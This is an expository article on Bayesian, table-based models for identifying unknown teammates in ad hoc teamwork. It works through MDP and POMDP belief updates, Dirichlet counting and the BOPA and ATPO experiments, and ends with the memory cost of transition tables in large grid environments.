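# Tabular Bayesian Models of Agent Behaviour and Their Limits in Large State and Observation Spaces

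## Identifying unknown teammates with Bayes' rule

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of building an agent that can join a team it has never trained with and help immediately. The team may come from another laboratory, have its own habits and share no communication protocol with the agent, so the agent has to infer what kind of team it has joined from what it perceives. It can do this by keeping a model of each team it has met before and using Bayes' rule to update the probability that each model fits the present team as evidence comes in. In the simplest version, every model is a table that holds a separate number for each move in each situation. Tables make the calculation exact, but they grow so fast with the size of the environment that researchers have had to use more compact models in larger environments.

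Bowling and McCracken worked on the problem in 2005, and Stone, Kaminka and colleagues posed it as a formal challenge to AI researchers in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010). In their opening example, a cyclist falls badly in a foreign park, and strangers run to help without knowing who has a phone, who knows first aid or who speaks which language.

Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, characterise the problem by three assumptions: the newcomer, or ad hoc agent, cannot coordinate with its teammates beforehand, it cannot change how they behave, and everyone shares a common objective. These assumptions simplify the mathematics because the agent can treat its teammates' behaviour as an unknown part of the environment to be inferred, and need not consider that they might be deceiving it. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) applies the setting to language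 models, with a benchmark in which they must adapt to one another in ordinary language without shared training.

### A team hunting a prey

The pursuit game, also known as predator-prey, is a standard test. *Making Friends on the Fly* (Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2017) uses a version in which four predators chase one prey on a rectangular grid whose edges wrap around. On every turn, each predator steps north, south, east or west or stays where it is, and the prey moves at random. The predators aim to occupy all four cells around the prey as quickly as possible, which ends the hunt. Three of the predators belong to an established team and the fourth is the ad hoc agent. Researchers usually evaluate ad hoc agents with this kind of substitution, which Stone and colleagues proposed. They replace a randomly chosen member of a working team with the agent under test and record how well the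 team then does.

Two of the teams in Barrett and colleagues' experiments show why it matters which team the agent has joined. A greedy predator heads for the nearest free cell next to the prey and ignores its teammates. A teammate-aware predator lets the predator farthest from the prey take its own nearest cell beside the prey, and plans a path around anything in the way.

Suppose an ad hoc agent and three teammates are trying to surround a prey. One teammate already holds the cell east of the prey, another is a few steps to the west, and the third is much farther west and slightly south. If the team is greedy, the nearer western predator walks straight to the western cell and the distant one ends up on the southern cell, which leaves the northern cell for the ad hoc agent. If the team is teammate-aware, the nearer predator leaves the western cell to the distant one and goes around the prey,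 for example by the north, which leaves the southern cell open. An ad hoc agent that mistakes one team for the other walks to a cell that a teammate is about to take.

### The environment as a Markov decision process

To calculate with this example, the agent needs a mathematical description of it. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set out the usual one. A state is a complete description of the environment at one moment; in the pursuit game it is the position of all four predators and the prey. An action is one of the agent's possible moves. A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of

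- a set of states and a set of actions,
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s,
- a reward R(s, a), which measures how good it is to take action a in state s.

The next state depends only on the present state and action, and earlier events add nothing to the prediction. This is the Markov property that gives the model its name. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and solving an MDP means finding the policy that earns the most reward in the long run. The usual way to define that is to count later rewards at a discount γ, a number between 0 and 1. The best long-run reward available after taking action a in state s then satisfies

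Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′ and the maximum over all next actions a′. The best policy picks the action with the highest Q in every state.

An MDP has room for only one decision-maker, though, and the pursuit game has four. The way round this is to fold the teammates into the environment. Write c for the combined move of the three teammates. The rules of the grid fix the chance T(s′ | s, a, c) of each next state once everyone has chosen a move. A model of team k supplies the missing piece, the probability πₖ(c | s) that this team makes the combined move c in state s. Multiplying the two and adding up over every combined move gives

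Pₖ(s′ | s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a, c) πₖ(c | s).

The left-hand side no longer includes the teammates, so the problem is an ordinary single-agent MDP whose transition probabilities reflect the habits of team k. Barrett and colleagues model each teammate separately and multiply the probabilities of their moves, which assumes that teammates choose independently given the state. Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues, in *Making Friends in the Dark* (2023), treat the whole team as one "meta-agent", so their formula also covers teams that follow a joint plan.

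Suppose the agent's model of the greedy team assigns probability 0.8 to the nearer western predator stepping east, and its model of the teammate-aware team assigns 0.2 to the same step. (Barrett and colleagues' greedy and teammate-aware predators are deterministic, but an agent might have estimates like these after watching a limited number of hunts.) If everything else about the turn is the same, the state with that predator one cell farther east has probability 0.8 in one MDP and 0.2 in the other. The agent therefore has two different environment models, even though the grid and its rules are the same in both.

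Teams can also differ in their goals. *RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2026) uses a foraging game in which agents collect apples, and a task sets the side from which each agent may approach an apple, for example one from the north and another from the south. A team-task combines a team's behaviour with its task, and the agent's library is the finite set of team-tasks it knows from experience. Changing the task changes the reward, which the agent may be unable to observe while it plays. It can still recognise the task because its teammates know the task and move accordingly, and Pₖ reflects their moves.

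### Bayes' rule over a library

The agent starts with a prior, a probability p(k) for each team-task k in the library. It then sees something happen. For each k it looks up the likelihood Lₖ, which is the probability that the model of team-task k gave to what has just happened. Bayes' rule gives the new probability

p′(k) = p(k) Lₖ / Σ p(j) Lⱼ,

with the sum running over the whole library. The denominator only makes the new probabilities add up to one. The result is the posterior, and it serves as the prior for the next turn.

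Suppose the library contains two teams, greedy and teammate-aware, which are equally likely at first. The nearer western predator then steps east, which has probability 0.8 under the greedy team and 0.2 under the teammate-aware team. The posterior probability of the greedy team is (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. Repeated updates are quicker to calculate with odds. Each such move multiplies the odds in favour of the greedy team by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so three in a row raise them from 1:1 to 64:1, a posterior of 64/65, or about 0.98. A move in the opposite direction, with the likelihoods reversed, would divide the odds by 4. A move that both teams would make with the same probability leaves the odds unchanged, however often the agent sees it.

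The prior matters less as evidence accumulates. If teammate-aware teams were nine times as common as greedy ones, the same three moves would raise the odds of a greedy team from 1:9 to 64:9, a posterior of about 0.88. However, a type with a prior of exactly zero keeps a posterior of zero, because multiplying zero by any likelihood gives zero.

Zeros in the likelihoods also cause trouble. If a model gives a move zero probability and a teammate makes it, the model's posterior drops to zero and stays there, even if the model predicted every other move correctly. Barrett and colleagues wanted their agent to cope with teams it had never met, for which every model in the library is somewhat wrong, so they softened the update. Their agent multiplies each model's probability by 1 − η(1 − Lₖ), with η at most 0.5, and then rescales. This is the polynomial weights algorithm from research on learning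 with imperfect advisers. With η = 0.5, the move that multiplied the odds by 4 now multiplies them by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5.

| Moves seen | Odds under Bayes' rule | Posterior of greedy team | Odds under polynomial weights | Probability of greedy team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.94 | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.98 | 3.4 | 0.77 |

The softer rule is slower but never discards a model for a single mistake, and it still converges on the true team if the library contains it. Barrett and colleagues preferred it for unfamiliar teams based on informal tests.

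Neither rule shows when the library is badly wrong. The probabilities must sum to one over the models the agent holds, so the agent can still favour one of them when the team is unlike any of them. In their survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2018), Albrecht and Stone call this family of methods type-based reasoning and count this problem among the main weaknesses of the approach.

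Modelling other agents goes back to game theory, beginning with Brown's fictitious play (1951), in which each player predicts the other's moves from the frequencies of its past moves. In Kalai and Lehrer's rational learning (1993), players hold Bayesian probabilities over one another's possible strategies and update them as the game goes on.

### When the agent sees only part of the grid

So far the agent has seen the whole board, but in *RecBayes* it sees only a five-by-five window of cells around itself. The grids are up to ten by ten, so on the largest ones three quarters of the cells are out of sight. An observation is the part of the state, possibly noisy, that the agent perceives, and a history is the sequence of its own actions and observations so far. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is an MDP with observations added, along with the probability O(o | s′, a)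 of observation o when action a has led to state s′.

An agent in a POMDP cannot observe its state directly, so it keeps a belief state, which is a probability for each possible state. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of four cells, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. The agent can try to move east or west. Each move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise, and the agent stays in place if it hits the wall at either end. It starts out equally likely to be in any of the three ordinary cells and moves east without seeing the goal. To be in cell 1 now, it must have started in cell 1 or 2 and slipped, which has probability 2 × ⅓ × 0.1, or about 0.07. To be in cell 2, it must have started in cell 1 and moved as intended, which has probability ⅓ × 0.9 = 0.3. To be in cell 4, it must have started there and moved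 east into the wall, which also has probability 0.3. Dividing by the total, about 0.67, gives 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45 for cells 1, 2 and 4. After a second move east, still without seeing the goal, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so the agent has probably been pushing against the eastern wall.

A correctly computed belief state is sufficient, meaning that remembering more of the history would not improve the agent's estimate of the current state.

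The agent keeps a single posterior over the team-tasks in its library and, for each team-task k, a belief state bₖ, which gives the probabilities of where everything is if k is the true team-task. It updates both by Bayes' rule. Each team-task needs its own belief state because a greedy predator and a teammate-aware one will have gone to different places while out of view.

The two calculations share most of their work. For team-task k, the probability of arriving in state s′ and seeing observation o there is

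Oₖ(o | s′, a) Σ Pₖ(s′ | s, a) bₖ(s),

summed over the previous states s. Adding this up over all s′ gives a single number, the probability of the observation under team-task k. Dividing by that number turns the individual terms into the new belief state. The same number is also the likelihood Lₖ that goes into the posterior. In the formula of Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues there is one more factor, the probability of the agent's own action, but it is the same for every team-task and cancels.

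An agent can therefore learn from what it doesn't see. Suppose the nearer western predator is just outside the agent's window, where a step east would bring it into view. The probability that the agent sees it next turn is 0.8 under the greedy model and 0.2 under the teammate-aware model. If the cell stays empty, the likelihoods are 0.2 and 0.8, so the odds shift by a factor of 4 towards the teammate-aware team.

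In practice, identification takes more than three moves. Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues ran these updates exactly, using their ATPO algorithm, on 11 small domains in which the agent saw neither the full state nor its teammates' actions. On average, the correct team-task became the most probable after 5 steps, though this took 10 to 15 steps in the hardest domains. Its probability reached about 0.7 after 10 steps and 0.9 after 20.

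### Best responses

Once the agent has identified its team, it can use a best response, which is the policy that does best given how the other agents behave. When the transition probabilities include the teammates' behaviour, computing a best response means solving the MDP or POMDP for that team-task, which the agent can do before it meets the team. This policy is the best one for these particular teammates and need not resemble good teamwork in general. Barrett and colleagues point out that imitating a mediocre team would limit how much the agent could help it.

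While the posterior is still spread out, the agent mixes its best responses in proportion to it:

π(a | h) = Σ p(k) πₖ(a | bₖ),

where h is the history and πₖ is the best response to team-task k. In the hunt above, the best response to the greedy team is to make for the northern cell and the best response to the teammate-aware team is to make for the southern one. The agent heads north with probability 0.5 before it has seen anything, then with probability 0.8, 0.94 and 0.98 as the three moves come in.

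How much the posterior weighting helps depends on how much the best responses differ. Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues compared their agent with a control that had the same best responses but picked one at random at every step. In a two-predator pursuit game where both the team and the task could vary, the control averaged a reward of 35 and the agent with the posterior averaged 83. Where only the teammate's behaviour varied, any of the best responses was nearly good enough, and the averages were 81 and 86, a small gap compared with the spread between trials.

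The mixture also gives an action no extra value for helping to tell two teams apart, because each best response is calculated as if the team-task were already known. An agent might do well to hang back for a turn and watch what the western predator does, but nothing in the formula would make it do so. Albrecht and Stone describe methods that plan for what an action will reveal about the other agent by calculating in advance how the probabilities would change along each possible course of play.

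### What the agent needs beforehand

The method has three inputs: something observable that differs between the team-tasks, a prior, and a model of each team-task.

Methods differ most in what they need to observe. PLASTIC (Barrett and colleagues) uses the full state and the teammates' actions. BOPA (2021) uses the full state without the actions, while PO-GPL uses the actions with only a partial view of the state. ATPO needs only the agent's own observations and actions. Less evidence per step generally slows identification, but a robot working beside people will rarely see the whole room, let alone have a record of everyone's actions.

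The prior is usually uniform because no better one is available, but Albrecht and Stone cite experiments in which the choice of prior had a lasting effect on an agent's reward.

Building the models takes the most work. Barrett and colleagues' agent can learn them by watching past teammates, because it observes the full state and the teammates' actions. ATPO doesn't observe these, so human experts built its models by hand as tables, 70 of them for the 11 domains.

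## What a tabular model stores and how it is updated

A table can hold counts that the agent collects while it plays, or a complete set of probabilities worked out beforehand. An agent that keeps counts learns how one particular teammate behaves, and every move it sees changes an entry. If the agent instead has a library of finished tables, their entries stay fixed and it updates only its posterior over the tables. Both approaches follow Bayes' rule, but counting requires the agent to observe more, because it has to see each move and recognise the state in which the teammate made it.

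### Counting a teammate's actions

A count table has one row for each state and one column for each action open to the teammate. Every entry starts at a small number α, the prior count, and the agent adds one to an entry each time it sees the teammate take that action in that state. If the teammate has m possible actions, the estimated probability of action c in state s is

P(c | s) = (α + nₛ(c)) / (mα + Nₛ),

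where nₛ(c) is the number of times the agent has seen c in state s, and Nₛ is the number of moves it has seen there in total. Apart from the prior counts, this is Brown's fictitious play with a separate tally for every state.

A teammate on a grid can go up, down, left or right, or stay put. With one prior count per action, the agent initially gives each action a probability of 1/5. It then sees the teammate act four times in the same state, going up three times and left once. The probability of "up" is now (1 + 3)/(5 + 4) = 4/9, "left" has 2/9, and the other three actions have 1/9 each. When the teammate is one cell further along, the agent reads a different row, where "up" still has a probability of 1/5 because each row is updated only from observations of its own state.

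The rule is an exact application of Bayes' rule. The agent is uncertain about a whole list of probabilities p₁, …, p₅, one for each action. The Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe that uncertainty, gives each such list a density proportional to

p₁^(α₁ − 1) × p₂^(α₂ − 1) × … × p₅^(α₅ − 1).

If "up" is the first action and "left" the third, the chance of seeing three moves up and one left is proportional to p₁³ × p₃. Multiplying this by the prior adds 3 to the exponent of p₁ and 1 to the exponent of p₃, so the posterior is again a Dirichlet distribution, with parameters 4, 1, 2, 1 and 1. The formula above gives its average.

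The agent needs only the average to choose its next move, because a strategy's expected payoff against a probability distribution over opponents equals its payoff against the average opponent (Ganzfried, 2025, *Consistent Opponent Modeling of Static Opponents in Imperfect-Information Games*). The size of the counts affects how much later moves change the prediction. Rows of 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 give the same prediction now, but four more observed moves could change the first prediction a lot and would barely change the second.

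The value of α therefore sets how fast the agent learns. With α = 0.1, the same four moves give "up" a probability of 3.1/4.5, or 0.69, and with α = 10 they give it 13/54, or 0.24. Any positive α also gives unseen actions a nonzero probability, so a surprising move can't rule out the model, as it could if a fixed table assigned that move zero.

The tabular model assumes that the teammate's probabilities don't change over time, so that old counts remain good evidence, and that each state has its own independent Dirichlet prior. Hoang and Low (2013), in *A General Framework for Interacting Bayes-Optimally with Self-Interested Agents*, call this the flat Dirichlet-multinomial prior and describe the independence assumption as "driven by computational convenience rather than scientific insight".

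### Acting on the counts

*Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Chalkiadakis and Boutilier, 2003) used such counts for an agent that also had to learn the game's transitions and rewards. The agent kept separate tables of Dirichlet counts for the other agent's actions in each state, the state that followed each joint action, and the rewards. It could update them because it observed the state, everyone's actions and the rewards.

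They used the counts to decide when learning is worthwhile. Their agent draws five possible games from its counts and solves each one, assuming that the partner will keep behaving as the counts predict. This gives five estimates of each action's value. The agent averages them and adds a bonus for what it might learn. Suppose going north averages 10 and going south averages 8, but north is worth only 5 in one of the five games. Discovering that this game is the real one would make the agent switch to south and gain 3. The agent would also gain 3 from discovering that it is in a game where south is worth 13. It would gain nothing from discovering that north is worth 12, since it would go north anyway. Each action's bonus is the average of its gains over the five games. The posterior-weighted mixture of best responses has no such bonus.

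One test of the method used a game with two good options and one safe one. Each player earns 10 if both choose the same good option, earns 2 if both play safe, and loses 20 if they choose different good options. When two copies of the learning agent played each other with a discount factor of 0.95, they settled on a good option in 25 of 30 runs. Three rival algorithms designed to find the good options did so in nearly every run, but they collected a lower total discounted reward because they incurred so many penalties along the way. With a discount factor of 0.75, however, the Bayesian agents did worse than WoLF-PHC, a general-purpose learning algorithm.

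When the penalty rose to 100, Bayesian agents with good prior information about the rewards settled for the safe option in most runs and still earned much more than the algorithms that kept trying. This seems right for an agent that cares about reward along the way, but such an agent may never learn the best joint plan. In a game with five states in a chain, where a small reward was available at once and a much larger one only at the far end, the agents found the best plan in 7 of 30 runs with a discount of 0.99.

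These problems are very small, and the method looks only one step ahead when valuing information, as Hoang and Low point out. The agents were also learning from each other, so each one's counts described a changing partner. The good results suggest that the method can still work when its assumption of a fixed partner is mildly violated, at least when there are only a few rows to fill.

### Counting when the state is hidden

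If the agent can't see the state, it doesn't know which row to update. Ganzfried gives the example of a poker opponent who folds without showing their cards. A player who keeps a separate tally for each hand can't tell which tally to add the fold to.

Ross, Chaib-draa and Pineau (2007), in *Bayes-Adaptive POMDPs*, deal with this by making the counts part of what is hidden. A Bayes-adaptive POMDP starts from an ordinary POMDP whose states, actions and observations the agent knows but whose probabilities it doesn't. It adds two count tables:

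- φ(s, a, s′), the number of times that action a in state s led to state s′,
- ψ(s′, a, o), the number of times that the agent received observation o when action a had led to s′.

As before, dividing an entry by its row total gives an estimated probability. The extended state is the triple (s, φ, ψ). Each time the environment moves, one entry of φ and one entry of ψ increase by one, so the extended state changes according to known rules. Learning an unknown POMDP therefore becomes a problem of acting in a known one, which has infinitely many states because the counts can grow without limit.

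The agent then keeps a belief state over these triples, with a separate copy of the counts for each possible history of the hidden state. Ross and colleagues use the tiger problem, in which a tiger sits behind one of two doors and the agent can listen before it opens one. They assume the agent doesn't know how accurate its hearing is. Its prior counts are 5 correct to 3 wrong for each door, which implies an accuracy of 62.5%, while the true accuracy is 85%.

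Suppose the agent starts with no idea where the tiger is and hears it on the left. There is now a 5/8 probability that the tiger is on the left and the agent heard correctly, and a 3/8 probability that it is on the right and the agent misheard. In the first case, the counts for a tiger on the left become 6 correct to 3 wrong. In the second, the counts for a tiger on the right become 5 correct to 4 wrong. The agent then hears "left" again, which had probability 6/9 in the first case and 4/9 in the second, so the probability that the tiger is on the left rises to 0.71. The first case's copy of the counts now implies 70% accuracy when the tiger is on the left, and the second case's copy implies 50% accuracy when it is on the right. The agent therefore has to infer how accurate its hearing is and where the tiger was together.

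Katt, Oliehoek and Amato (*Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, 2018) caution that the true counts, which the agent never sees, converge on the right proportions as experience accumulates, but that the agent's beliefs about those counts may not.

These counts are easy to confuse with counts of a teammate's actions, because both use Dirichlet priors and both are updated by adding one. A row of teammate counts records which actions the teammate chose in a given state, while a row of φ records which states followed when the agent took a given action in a given state. φ has no column for a teammate, so if a teammate is present, its habits become mixed up with the rules of the grid, and an agent that met a new team would have to learn both again.

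Follow, a test problem from Ross and colleagues, lies between the two. A robot has to stay close to one of two people without knowing which of them it is following. It knows how its own movements and sensors work but not the people's habits, so it keeps five counts for each person, one for each possible move. The counts apply wherever the person is standing, so the table is far smaller than one with a row for every state. The second person goes east 80% of the time, but the robot's prior puts this at 30%. Over 100 episodes the robot learned both people's habits well enough to improve its reward, provided it was careful about which combinations of counts and states to keep in memory. When it kept 64 at random, it did no better than with its prior.

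### A library of complete tables

An agent with a library doesn't learn any probabilities during play. For each team-task it holds

- a transition table Pₖ(s′ | s, a), which already includes the teammates' behaviour,
- an observation table Oₖ(o | s, a),
- a reward table,
- a best response, calculated in advance from the other three.

*Helping People on the Fly* (Ribeiro, Faria and colleagues, 2021) introduced BOPA, which handles the simpler case in which the agent sees the whole state, so it needs no observation table or belief state. After each move, BOPA looks up the probability of the observed state change in each transition table and multiplies that table's posterior probability by it.

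Ribeiro's doctoral thesis, *Ad Hoc Teamwork in Realistic Environments* (2025), reports a test in which two agents have to press two buttons at the same moment, and the newcomer doesn't know which of three button layouts is in use. On a five-by-five grid with a teammate that played optimally, BOPA needed 5.8 steps on average, compared with 5.3 for an agent that knew the layout and 105 for one that moved at random. With a teammate that failed to act 30% of the time, BOPA needed 8.5 steps and the informed agent 6.7. With a teammate that moved at random, BOPA needed 169 steps and the informed agent 86, although both figures varied enormously between trials. BOPA can infer the layout only from its teammate's movements, so a teammate that moves at random gives it no useful evidence and may mislead it.

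### One step of ATPO

ATPO removes the assumption that the agent sees the state. Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues first tested it in three domains in *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks* (2022), then extended the test to eleven in *Making Friends in the Dark*.

1. It draws an action a from the mixture Σ p(k) πₖ(a | bₖ), carries it out and receives an observation o.
2. For each team-task k, it updates the belief state bₖ from the transition and observation tables, which also gives the likelihood Lₖ of the observation.
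3. It multiplies each p(k) by Lₖ and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

A small example shows how the steps fit together. A robot stands at a workshop bench, and its human teammate is either at the bench or in the storeroom. The robot can see only the bench, and it fails to notice a person there one time in five. In team-task A the teammate assembles parts, so they stay at the bench if they are already there and otherwise come to it with probability 0.8. In team-task B the teammate sorts stock, so they stay in the storeroom if they are already there and otherwise go to it with probability 0.8. The robot's best response is to fetch parts in A and to wait at the bench in B. The robot starts with equal probabilities for everything. It waits twice, and sees nobody the first time and the teammate the second time.

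| | A, nobody seen | B, nobody seen | A, then teammate seen | B, then teammate seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the teammate is at the bench, before the step | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| The same, after the teammate's move but before looking | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.004 |
| Likelihood of what the robot saw | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.003 |
| Posterior of the team-task | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

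After the first step the robot leans towards B, and it would go for parts with a probability of only 0.23. It still thinks that, if A is true, the teammate is more likely than not at the bench and the robot missed them. A single sighting there then reverses the posterior, because a sighting was very unlikely under B. The robot never averages the two belief states, so the team-tasks in a library can have different sets of states, provided that the agent's actions and possible observations are the same in all of them.

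The factor that cancels in the published formula, the probability π(a | h) of the agent's own action, appears in every term:

p′(k) = p(k) π(a | h) Lₖ / Σ p(j) π(a | h) Lⱼ.

The agent calculates a single mixture from its history and draws its action from it, so π(a | h) is the same whichever team-task is true and cancels when the posterior is normalised. In the workshop the robot waited with probability 0.5 at the first step. Including this factor gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.07 for A and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.92 = 0.23 for B, so the posterior for A is 0.07/0.30 ≈ 0.23, as in the table. Using πₖ(a | bₖ), the probability under the best response to team-task k, would be a mistake because the robot would treat actions based on its own guesses as evidence for those guesses. For example, the best response to A never waits, so the robot's own decision to wait would eliminate A.

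The update doesn't use the reward table, because the agent never sees a reward. The table is used only to compute the best responses. The update therefore can't distinguish two team-tasks that have the same transition and observation tables but different goals. Usually, though, the teammate's movements reveal the goal, as in ATPO's gridworld, where two agents have to reach two goal cells and the teammate always walks to the nearest one.

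Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how much ATPO can lose compared with an agent that knew the team-task from the start. One term in it is √(T/2) × (R/(1 − γ))², where T is the number of steps and R is the largest reward. With their own settings of R = 100, γ = 0.95 and 50 steps, this term is 20 million, but the total loss over 50 steps can't exceed 200,000. Even an agent that always chose the worst action would satisfy the limit, so the evidence for ATPO comes from the experiments.

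### How well the library worked

The experiments covered 70 POMDPs in 11 domains: an open gridworld, three versions of a two-predator pursuit game, a power plant that a robot and a human explore or clean up, five building maps with walls and collisions, and a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Each had one teammate. Ribeiro and colleagues solved each POMDP beforehand with Perseus, an algorithm that improves a policy at a sample of belief states, so the best responses were approximate even though the Bayesian updating was exact. They ran each agent 32 times in each domain and picked the true team-task at random from the library.

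They scaled ATPO's rewards so that 0 matches an agent that acts at random and 100 matches one that sees the whole state and knows the team-task. ATPO scored between 84 and 99.7. The table below adds two other agents, scaled the same way from the average rewards they report. One has ATPO's limited view but knows the team-task. The other follows one of ATPO's best responses, chosen at random at each step.

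| Domain | Knows the team-task | ATPO | Random choice from the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 98 | 90 | 38 |
| Pursuit, task varies | 94 | 87 | 42 |
| Pursuit, teammate varies | 97 | 96 | 91 |
| Pursuit, both vary | 92 | 89 | 21 |
| Power plant | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| NTU map | 93 | 92 | 93 |
| ISR map | 99 | 92 | 73 |
| MIT map | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pentagon map | 100 | 93 | 72 |
| CIT map | 99 | 94 | 90 |
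| Overcooked | 100 | 84 | 87 |

The last column shows that an agent that made no attempt to identify the team-task did as well as ATPO on the MIT map, so ATPO's near-perfect result there is not evidence that it can identify the task. The gridworld and the two pursuit games in which the task varied are much better evidence. In those, choosing the wrong best response hurt performance badly, and ATPO closed most of the gap between guessing the task and knowing it.

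ATPO was weakest in Overcooked, where the agent passes onions and plates to a cook. The cook may be one of four types: one acts optimally, one acts at random, and two are optimal but always collect ingredients from the same end of the counter. ATPO averaged a reward of 25.3, less than the 27.9 from picking a library policy at random. Hidden information can't explain this, because the agent sees the whole state in this domain, and BOPA did no better at 24.8. An agent that knew which cook it had met averaged 39.0.

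These differences are weak evidence that one agent is better than another. A team earns 100 points for delivering one soup and loses a point for every other step, so a trial ends either well above zero or at about −50, and the standard deviations are around 65. With 32 trials, each average is uncertain by roughly ±12 points. The 2.6-point difference between ATPO and random picking is well within that range, and the 14-point difference between ATPO and the informed agent amounts to about three more trials without a soup. The experiment is best read as finding no benefit from identifying the cook, though it was too small to rule one out.

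Identification mostly worked. The probability of the correct team-task averaged about 0.9 after 20 steps and was close to 1 by the end of the trials, which lasted 50 to 85 steps. In the smaller domains, the correct team-task became the most probable after only three or four steps. ATPO was slower than BOPA, as expected of an agent that observes less, and the delay lowered its reward. ATPO averaged 86.5 in the gridworld and 75.7 on the CIT map, compared with 93.4 and 84.9 for BOPA.

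Ribeiro and colleagues then enlarged the gridworld library one team-task at a time, from 2 to 32, with 32 trials at each size. The relative score drifted down but stayed above 70. Adding candidates does little to slow Bayesian updating. Going from 2 to 32 equally likely team-tasks lowers the starting odds of the right one from 1:1 to 1:31, and evidence that favours it by a factor of four at each step makes that up in three steps. A bigger difficulty is probably that the candidates become more alike. The grid has 25 cells and each task uses two as goals, so 32 tasks must share some, and a teammate walking towards a shared goal doesn't reveal which task it has. This was also the easiest way to enlarge a library, since only the goals varied and the teammate always behaved the same way.

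### When the right table is missing

In every one of these trials the true team-task was in the library. Ganzfried shows what can happen otherwise, with an opponent in rock-paper-scissors who plays each option a third of the time. The library contains three strategies, with these probabilities for rock, paper and scissors:

- 0.2, 0.4, 0.4
- 0.6, 0.3, 0.1
- 0.2, 0.3, 0.5

None of the three strategies is right, but their average is exactly a third for each option, so an agent that starts with equal probabilities for the strategies predicts the opponent perfectly. Its prediction then gets worse as it gathers evidence. For every three throws in which the opponent plays each option once, the likelihoods are 0.032, 0.018 and 0.030, so the first strategy gains on the others. After 300 throws in those proportions, it leads its nearest rival by about 635 to 1, and the agent is practically certain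 that the opponent plays rock only a fifth of the time.

A count table does not have this problem, because its Dirichlet prior covers every possible mixture of the three options. After 300 throws, its estimates would typically be within about 0.03 of the true probabilities. But rock-paper-scissors has only one state, whereas in the pursuit game the agent would need a similar number of observations for every row of the table.

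## How the tables grow with states, observations and history

If every row of a table needs hundreds of observations, a table with a million rows is impractical to fill, and the number of rows alone is a common reason for abandoning tables. In *RecBayes*, Ribeiro and colleagues call tabular models "unfeasible to set up" in large environments. Their earlier agent, ATPO, used tables in environments with at most 4,831 states. The *RecBayes* environments have up to 970,200 states and, by their count, up to 2¹²⁵ possible observations.

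The argument that table growth limits tabular agents rests on the assumptions that every state needs its own entry, that a computer must store every entry, and that the agent must use every entry when it plans. All three hold for a table built in the most obvious way, but each can fail, and how far a tabular agent can scale depends on which of them hold in a given environment.

### Counting the states

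The number of states grows quickly because a state records the positions of everything at once, so the possibilities multiply. The CIT map in ATPO's experiments has 70 free cells. Two agents that can't share a cell have 70 × 69 = 4,830 possible arrangements, and one extra state for a finished task makes 4,831. The two *RecBayes* sizes fit three objects, such as two predators and a prey. On a seven-by-seven grid this gives 49³ = 117,649 states, and on a ten-by-ten grid 100 × 99 × 98 = 970,200. (The smaller figure lets objects share a cell and the larger one doesn't.)

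Adding a third or fourth teammate increases the number of states far more than slightly enlarging the grid. The pursuit game of Barrett and colleagues has four predators and a prey, so it would have 100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96, or about 9 billion, states on a ten-by-ten grid. Adding a single apple that may or may not still be there doubles the total.

A better state description can sometimes eliminate most states. In ATPO's pursuit games, Ribeiro and colleagues recorded only the teammate's and the prey's positions relative to the agent. On a five-by-five grid, that takes 25 × 25 = 625 states, plus one for the finished hunt, whereas three absolute positions would take 15,625. The same description would reduce the ten-by-ten grid from 970,200 states to 9,702. This works only if the edges wrap around and every part of the grid is alike, because with walls, the agent's own position matters too.

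### Storing the transitions

A dense transition table has an entry for every combination of a state, an action and a next state, so its size is the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With five actions, the CIT map needs 5 × 4,831², or about 117 million entries. At 8 bytes each, they take up 0.9 GB, which fits on a laptop. The ten-by-ten grid has about 200 times as many states, so its table has about 40,000 times as many entries. That is 4.7 trillion entries, or 38 TB, for each team-task in the library.

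Almost all of those entries are zero, because nothing on a grid moves more than one cell per turn. Once the agent has chosen its action, the other two objects each have at most five possible moves, so there are at most 25 next states. A sparse table stores only the entries for these states, each labelled with its state. For the ten-by-ten grid, that is at most 970,200 × 5 × 25, or about 121 million entries, roughly as many as in the dense table for the CIT map.

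| Environment | States | Dense table | Sparse table |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIT map, two agents | 4,831 | 117 million entries, 0.9 GB | 0.24 million entries, 4 MB |
| 7 × 7 grid, three objects | 117,649 | 69 billion entries, 554 GB | 15 million entries, 0.2 GB |
| 10 × 10 grid, three objects | 970,200 | 4.7 trillion entries, 38 TB | 121 million entries, 1.9 GB |
| 10 × 10 grid, four objects | 94 million | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ entries | 59 billion entries, 0.9 TB |
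| 10 × 10 grid, five objects | 9 billion | 4.1 × 10²⁰ entries | 28 trillion entries, 450 TB |

The sparse sizes assume 8 bytes for each probability and 8 for each label. The CIT figure includes the chance that the agent's own moves fail, as they sometimes do in ATPO's experiments. The grid figures leave this out, and including it would double their sparse tables. If the teammates are deterministic, like the greedy predators, the tables are smaller.

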